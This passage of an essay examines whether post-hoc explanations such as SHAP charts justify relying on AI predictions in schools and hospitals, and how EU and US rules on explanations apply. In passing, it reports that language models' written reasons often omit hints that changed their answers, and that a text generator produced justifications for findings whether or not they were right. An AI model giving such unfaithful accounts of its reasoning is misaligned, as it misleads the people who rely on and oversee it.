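The homework also poses a practical difficulty. By the middle of the semester, a student's mark for the second assignment is final, so the student can't act on a counterfactual in which a better mark on it leads to a pass. An instructor could still go over that week's material with the student, but the improvement would affect the model's prediction only if later scores went up.

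For the work still to come, the course's grading rules are a better guide than either method. Homework counts for 40% of the grade, the two exams for another 40%, and labs and online activities for 10% each. All 14 homework assignments have equal weight, so each is worth just under 3% of the grade. A student can therefore work out exactly how much a better mark would add. The model ranks early homework above later homework, which may help identify students in trouble, but it would be bad advice to tell students that the later assignments matter less.

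### From a SHAP chart to an intervention

Some systems go further and turn the chart into a recommendation. Ouassil, Jebbeari and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Actionable Explainability for MOOC Dropout Intervention Using Clickstream Learning Analytics*, describe one for large open online courses. It works in five steps:

- Count each learner's actions per week, such as videos watched and problems tried, and note how far each count falls below the median for learners who stayed.
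- Predict the probability that the learner will drop out.
- If it is 50% or higher, calculate SHAP values for that learner.
- Find the feature that raises the predicted risk most.
- Look up that feature in a fixed table of rules and suggest the matching message, such as a prompt to practise, review a video or ask for help.

The researchers tested the prediction step on a public dataset, where the best model was correct in 85.79% of cases. They write that instructors and learners still need to establish whether the message's suggestions are appropriate, feel like pressure or have any effect.

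The table of rules assumes that the feature with the largest SHAP value is also the best thing to change, which the prediction doesn't test. For the flagged student in the invented early-warning system, missed lessons, late work and fee support all have a value of 20, so the software would need a way to break the tie. If it chose missed lessons, the student might follow the advice to attend and still be flagged, because changing features with equal SHAP values can have unequal effects. If it chose fee support, there would be no sensible message to send.

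Advice that lowers the predicted risk may not help the learner. A message that persuades a bored learner to click through more pages will probably lower the predicted risk, since the model counts clicks, but the learner may be no more likely to stay. The system's main suggestions are about navigating the course, returning to it and completing sessions, all of which a learner can do without learning much.

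A second system shows that reading a SHAP chart literally could lead to odd conclusions. Arslan, Gaftandzhieva and colleagues trained a model on data from 642 students in a programming course at the University of Plovdiv (*Ex-ADA*, 2026). For one student, the chart starts at an average risk of 0.48 and ends at 0.36. Practical work in the second midterm lowers the predicted risk by 0.06, and the quiz in the same midterm raises it by 0.02. Across the whole class, higher quiz scores generally went with a higher predicted risk.

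If nobody checks it, a table of rules could include advice that no teacher would give, such as doing worse in a quiz. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects uneven study habits. It may also arise because quiz and practical scores usually rise together, and the model uses one to correct for the other. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right. The paper still describes its charts as actionable insights for instructors, but it evaluates the accuracy of the predictions, not the results of acting on them.

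### Trust and student outcomes

In education, experiments on trust often use students as participants. In *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques*, students at the University of Maribor saw predictions of their own results in a course, with eight types of explanation. They most trusted a bar graph of the features behind their own prediction. They trusted explanations of how certain the prediction was less, although a student needs that information to decide whether to worry.

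The same paper describes two earlier experiments with mixed results. Ooge and colleagues added explanations to a website that recommends maths exercises. Trust rose when they measured it with several questions about different aspects of it, but not when they used a one-dimensional measure. Conati and colleagues found that explaining the hints in a tutoring program increased trust, but improved understanding of the hints only among students who were good readers.

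Teachers also say they want transparency. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nazaretsky and colleagues that found transparency essential for increasing teachers' trust in educational AI. Swamy and colleagues' interviews show why trust is a poor measure of success, since teachers trusted a deliberately wrong chart almost as often as chance would predict.

There is some evidence that automated feedback and warnings can change behaviour. Bueno and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Demszky and colleagues in which automated feedback led teachers to build on students' ideas up to 24% more. According to Arslan and colleagues, students at the University of the South Pacific became significantly more active online after an early-warning tool was introduced. Neither result shows what an explanation adds to a prediction. The second also comes from a comparison over time, so another change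 at the university may explain it.

Lu and colleagues leave the effect on students' results to future work, and Swamy and colleagues do the same for the course changes their teachers proposed. A university could test the effect on results without much difficulty by randomly assigning instructors to receive either a list of flagged students or the same list with explanations, and then comparing how many of the flagged students passed. To find out whether the content of the explanations mattered, it could give a third group general advice on helping students who fall behind. If flagged students in the third group did as well as those whose instructors received explanations, the instructors would not have needed the SHAP charts.

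## Whether an explanation justifies relying on a prediction

A trial like that could show whether the charts help instructors on average, but not whether the chart for one student gives an instructor reason to believe the prediction about that student.

Explaining a prediction means saying what produced it, but justifying reliance on it requires evidence that supports acting on it. Under Model 2, "fee support, together with missed lessons or late work" fully explains why the school flagged the student, but gives the teacher little reason to think that the student will fail. If 70 of the last 100 students the school flagged had gone on to fail a course, that record would support offering help, even if nobody knew how the model worked. It would support a phone call home better than moving the student to a lower class, because the evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

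In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) complains that work on explainable medical AI has concentrated on explanation and neglected justification. Many people assume that explaining a recommendation also justifies relying on it. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) describe a "justification problem", according to which clinicians who can't understand how a system reached its recommendation aren't justified in accepting it.

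### The argument and its first premise

The usual argument for relying on an explained prediction has three premises:

1. The explanation shows what the model relied on.
2. The reader can tell good grounds from bad ones.
3. A prediction made on good grounds is more likely to be right.

A reader who sees good grounds in the explanation is justified in relying on the prediction. A cardiologist reasons this way when they see NT-proBNP at the top of a chart, recognise it as a sign of a strained heart, and accept the warning.

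The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the first premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary, so a simpler post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a separate procedure constructs the explanation afterwards, so the explanation approximates the system's outputs and does not describe how the system reasons.

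The best reply is that a statement can be incomplete without being false. "Without fee support, this student would score 50" is much shorter than either formula and exactly true of both models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls this idea bounded factivity, meaning that an explanation can be true within limits that its users acknowledge. Scientists likewise learn from models that deliberately simplify the world.

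However, most charts come without a description of their limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing definite about a complex model. It becomes informative only if the reader also knows, for example, that the model is simple or that the explanation stays the same for similar cases. The developer would have to supply that information. The identical SHAP charts for Models 1 and 2 are a small example. Language models' written reasons also often leave out hints that changed their answers. Hatherley adds that a doctor with an explanation has to evaluate both the classifier and the explainer. The first premise may be true of a particular tool, but somebody has to test it, because the chart isn't evidence of its own accuracy.

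### Recognising good grounds

Some experiments cast doubt on the second premise. Heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, and doctors tended to trust maps that matched what they already knew. Hatherley and colleagues cite further results on both sides. Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that "placebic" explanations, which contain no information about the recommendation, could produce about as much self-reported trust as real ones. But in a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which supports the premise for some experts and tasks.

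Suppose a model is more accurate than doctors because it has found a pattern they don't know about. Its reasons will then look odd in the very cases where it could improve on their judgement, and doctors who accept only familiar reasons will reject those predictions. Better charts would not prevent this. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, similarly suggest that systems that do well in the laboratory often bring little improvement in practice partly because it is hard to persuade clinicians to consider a recommendation that departs from guidelines or their own intuition. But odd reasons can also be a sign of a fault, and a doctor can't tell a fault from a real discovery by the chart alone, because the difference shows up in patients' outcomes.

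### Good grounds and right predictions

The third premise sounds like common sense, but it is a claim about frequencies. Good grounds are evidence for a prediction only if they accompany right predictions more often than wrong ones:

odds of being right, given good grounds = odds before × P(good grounds | right) / P(good grounds | wrong)

Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 patients, so the odds are 4 to 1. An expert reads all 100 explanations without knowing the outcomes and marks those whose grounds look good. Here are two possible results:

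| | Right predictions with good grounds (of 80) | Wrong predictions with good grounds (of 20) | Chance of being right, good grounds | Chance of being right, other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative explanations | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Informative explanations | 72 | 8 | 90% | 40% |

In the first row, the expert approves of most of the explanations but learns nothing from them about which predictions are right. Chapagai and colleagues came close to this result with chest X-ray maps at two of their three sites, although they measured how concentrated the maps were rather than asking an expert. A hospital could fill in the same table for its own software before deciding whether to show explanations.

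The best defence of the third premise is that good grounds matter when circumstances change. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays. Its performance collapsed at other hospitals because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used only for high-risk intensive-care patients. Although the machine was a bad medical reason for a prediction, it was a good predictor at Mount Sinai. Knowing that the model relied on it would have shown that the model's good record could not be expected to continue elsewhere, but not that any particular prediction at Mount Sinai was wrong.

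That information is very useful to a developer, or to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, but less useful to a doctor at Mount Sinai with one patient. Its usefulness also depends on whether the explanation accurately shows how the model works. Amann and colleagues expect explanation methods to reveal such errors before clinical validation. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that explanations may fail to reveal misleading cues of this kind.

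### Relying on validated performance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They want developers to validate models rigorously, both where they were developed and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, does recommend explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. On this view, an explanation can help to find faults in a model, but a doctor's reason for relying on a prediction should be how well the model has performed in validation.

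One objection is that a track record is an average. If a classifier is right for 90% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether this patient is among the other 10%. Separate results for different groups of patients give a more specific estimate, and so can the model's own confidence. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, confidence separated right from wrong predictions better than heat maps did. Neither helps much with a patient unlike anyone in the validation data, but an explanation is no safer to rely on if nobody has tested it on such patients.

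The other objection is that staff may ignore a validated tool. Amann and colleagues describe software that analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency line and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of arrests. On past calls, the software recognised more, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers who received none, because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts. They knew how well the software had performed, but it didn't show them what had triggered an alert or how confident it was.

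Amann and colleagues suspect that the cause was a lack of trust in the software, and an explanation might have increased that trust. False alarms are another likely cause. Fewer than 1% of the calls concern a cardiac arrest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls do, and that the software detects 85 of them but also raises a false alarm for 2% of the other 9,900 calls, or 198 calls. Only 30% of the alerts are then correct, and dispatchers will soon notice that most are wrong.

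But 30% is ample justification for asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, as the protocol requires. The question takes seconds, and a patient who needs chest compressions is unlikely to survive 15 minutes without them. An explanation might have persuaded dispatchers to ask, but they had good reason to ask without one.

### The comparison with drugs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should care more about evidence that a treatment or model works than about an account of how it works, because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood.

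Amann and colleagues make a similar comparison with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general how such a test works but can't explain an individual result. They rely on it anyway, so medical practice doesn't require an explanation of every result before it is used. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories know from the chemistry of a blood test what can spoil a result. For example, damaged red cells release potassium, which makes the potassium reading too high. Hospitals seldom have a comparable list of what will make a neural network's predictions wrong.

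The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than developers usually meet. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, but developers often validate a classifier by checking its predictions against old records. The Copenhagen software did well on old calls, but the randomised trial found no significant benefit. Scanners, patients and record-keeping also differ between hospitals, so a classifier's inputs vary in a way that a drug's composition does not. London's argument therefore supports relying on an unexplained model if it has improved outcomes in similar hospitals and somebody keeps checking its results.

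### Models that experts can read

Rudin also rejects post-hoc explanations as a basis for important decisions, but she wants developers to replace opaque models with ones that people can read directly. The first premise is then true by design. A teacher with the formula for Model 2 would see immediately that ending the absences would not remove the flag.

The main dispute is whether readable models are less accurate. Amann and colleagues think that readable methods such as logistic regression predict less well than neural networks for many purposes, so developers must trade accuracy against explainability. Rudin argues that this supposed trade-off often comes from poor modelling. The answer probably depends on the data. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as school records. In Pittsburgh, simple flags caught nearly as many cases of chronic absence as the algorithm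 did. It is harder to see how a short list of rules could classify an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

Amann and colleagues note that people can interpret even a readable type of model only when the model is simple enough and has few enough inputs, so a regression with 300 terms may be no more help to a doctor than a neural network.

A readable model doesn't establish the other two premises. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people given a transparent model can be less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they have too much information to take in. A teacher who reads that Model 2 adds 20 points for fee support still needs data on outcomes to know whether students with fee support fail more often, as with any model. But the teacher or a parent can see the rule and object to it.

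### Functional understanding

Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can give functional understanding even if they only approximate a model's reasoning. This understanding includes being able to predict how the model's output will change when its inputs change, an ability that explanations improved in a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, which they cite. They say a doctor with this ability can better judge how much weight to give the output and can explain the decision to the patient. They also quote critics, Babic and colleagues (2021), who call what users gain "ersatz understanding".

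Which side is right depends on the explanation. Functional understanding is close to simulatability, and researchers can measure whether an explanation provides it. The teacher would gain functional understanding of Model 2 from the list of feature sets that guarantee a flag, but not from the SHAP chart, which is identical for Model 1. Functional understanding concerns the software, not the patient, so a doctor can't learn from it which treatment would help.

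Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may be unable to justify a model's outputs. They propose combining them with what Theunissen and Browning (2022) call "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, what choices they made and how they tried to avoid bias. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. Much of this belongs in a good validation report, so their position is closer to Ghassemi and colleagues' than the title of their paper suggests. The remaining dispute is over how much the explanation adds. In the trials with clinicians, the average benefit over advice alone was small or uncertain.

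### Human experts rationalise too

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics apply a double standard by demanding more of software than of doctors. Doctors' explanations often don't describe how they actually reached their judgements, and can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet people rely on them.

A reason can justify a conclusion without having produced it. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia on a hunch and then cites a fever and crackling sounds in the lower lung. A colleague can take the patient's temperature and listen to the chest. If both signs are there, they support the diagnosis, even if the doctor noticed them only afterwards. A language model's written reason can work in the same way, provided the reader checks the findings it cites. The findings then justify the diagnosis, and the model's reason only draws attention to them.

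An unchecked reason is much weaker evidence than a checked one. By the formula above, a reason supports a diagnosis only to the extent that a reason for a wrong diagnosis would have been harder to find. The text generator in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment produced text supporting the classifier's finding whether or not the finding was right. A doctor who can argue equally well for any diagnosis deserves the same caution, and colleagues who know this will discount the doctor's arguments.

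People don't rely only on experts' stated reasons. Doctors also have qualifications and a record, and colleagues can question them. Many schools and universities guard against rationalisation by marking exams anonymously, because nobody can tell from a marker's comments whether the student's name affected the grade. The fact that people rationalise is therefore a poor argument for tolerating unfaithful explanations of software, since institutions treat rationalisation as a problem too. Software is also easier to check, because a tester can run a classifier again with one feature changed but can't do the same with a teacher who already knows the student.

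Hatherley and colleagues illustrate a further problem with insincere reasons by imagining a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but really fears for their own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money won't change the manager's mind. Similarly, if a parent reads "missed lessons and late work" under Model 2, getting the student to school every day won't remove the flag. Someone who wants to change or contest a result needs to know what produced it.

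### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

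In education, Annex III lists systems that determine admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. Automated essay scoring falls under learning outcomes. It is less clear whether a dropout warning does, and few students could claim that an offer of tutoring harmed them. A school that used the warning to deny a student a place on a course would be much more likely to owe an explanation.

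In health, the list includes systems that determine eligibility for public healthcare, set health insurance prices, classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients. It would probably cover software like Copenhagen's. Most diagnostic software, such as an X-ray classifier, would instead be high-risk because it is a medical device. Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason, so it gives most patients no right to an explanation of a software diagnosis.

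It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new timetable postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part, so an organisation could argue that it doesn't have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation until December 2027. A court may have to decide.

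A SHAP chart alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show what role the score had, such as whether a counsellor reviewed it or could overrule it. The chart might help to describe the main elements of a decision that rested largely on the score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* goes further and says it is hard to imagine that current local post-hoc methods could be appropriate under the Act. Article 86 doesn't mention faithfulness. A court could well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but the Article sets no test for this, and a person given a fluent generated reason can't easily tell if it is false.

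### The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. The Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the leading ruling, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The Court ruled that those responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data were used and how.

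Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Article 86. A generated reason that only sounded right would not comply. "Flagged for missed lessons and late work" would fail under Model 2 because it omits fee support, which the model used. A SHAP chart would name all three features, but it wouldn't show how the model combines them or what would have changed the result. A counterfactual from rerunning the model, such as "Without fee support, the school would not have flagged you", fits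 the ruling better. The ruling doesn't specify how to verify an explanation, so a national court might need an expert to run such tests.

The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually doesn't apply when a doctor or teacher genuinely considers the case and decides for themselves. But the Court had ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The right could therefore apply if a school routinely followed its software's flags, even if a teacher signed every decision.

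### The US rule on reviewing the basis

The American rule helps determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device, but it gives patients no right to an explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

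Many classifiers are not exempt, whatever explanation they offer. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so adding a heat map can't exempt an X-ray classifier. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example. A model like Brown and colleagues', which predicts death or intensive care within 24 hours, would probably fail the fourth criterion too.

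For software that uses ordinary medical records for less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data it is based on and the validation results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Such a warning would have helped with Kamalov's dementia charts, which attributed part of the prediction to scans that patients had never had.

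One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the rest of the patient's record. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails the fourth criterion, for three reasons:

- Clinicians can't see exactly which information it takes from the record and the report.
- They don't know enough about the development and validation data to judge whether the results would apply to their own patients.
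- They can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

A SHAP chart could solve the third problem and perhaps part of the first, but not the second. A developer who wants the exemption must therefore provide evidence about validation and also show what influenced the recommendation.

The guidance doesn't use the word "faithfulness", but a chart that names the wrong variables doesn't show what influenced a recommendation. But the FDA doesn't ask for a deletion test or any other evidence that an explanation is accurate. It says only that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their software meets the criterion. A generated reason that cited sensible variables could do well in such a test even if the classifier had used different ones. Because exempt software doesn't need the agency's clearance, the FDA might never examine the explanation.
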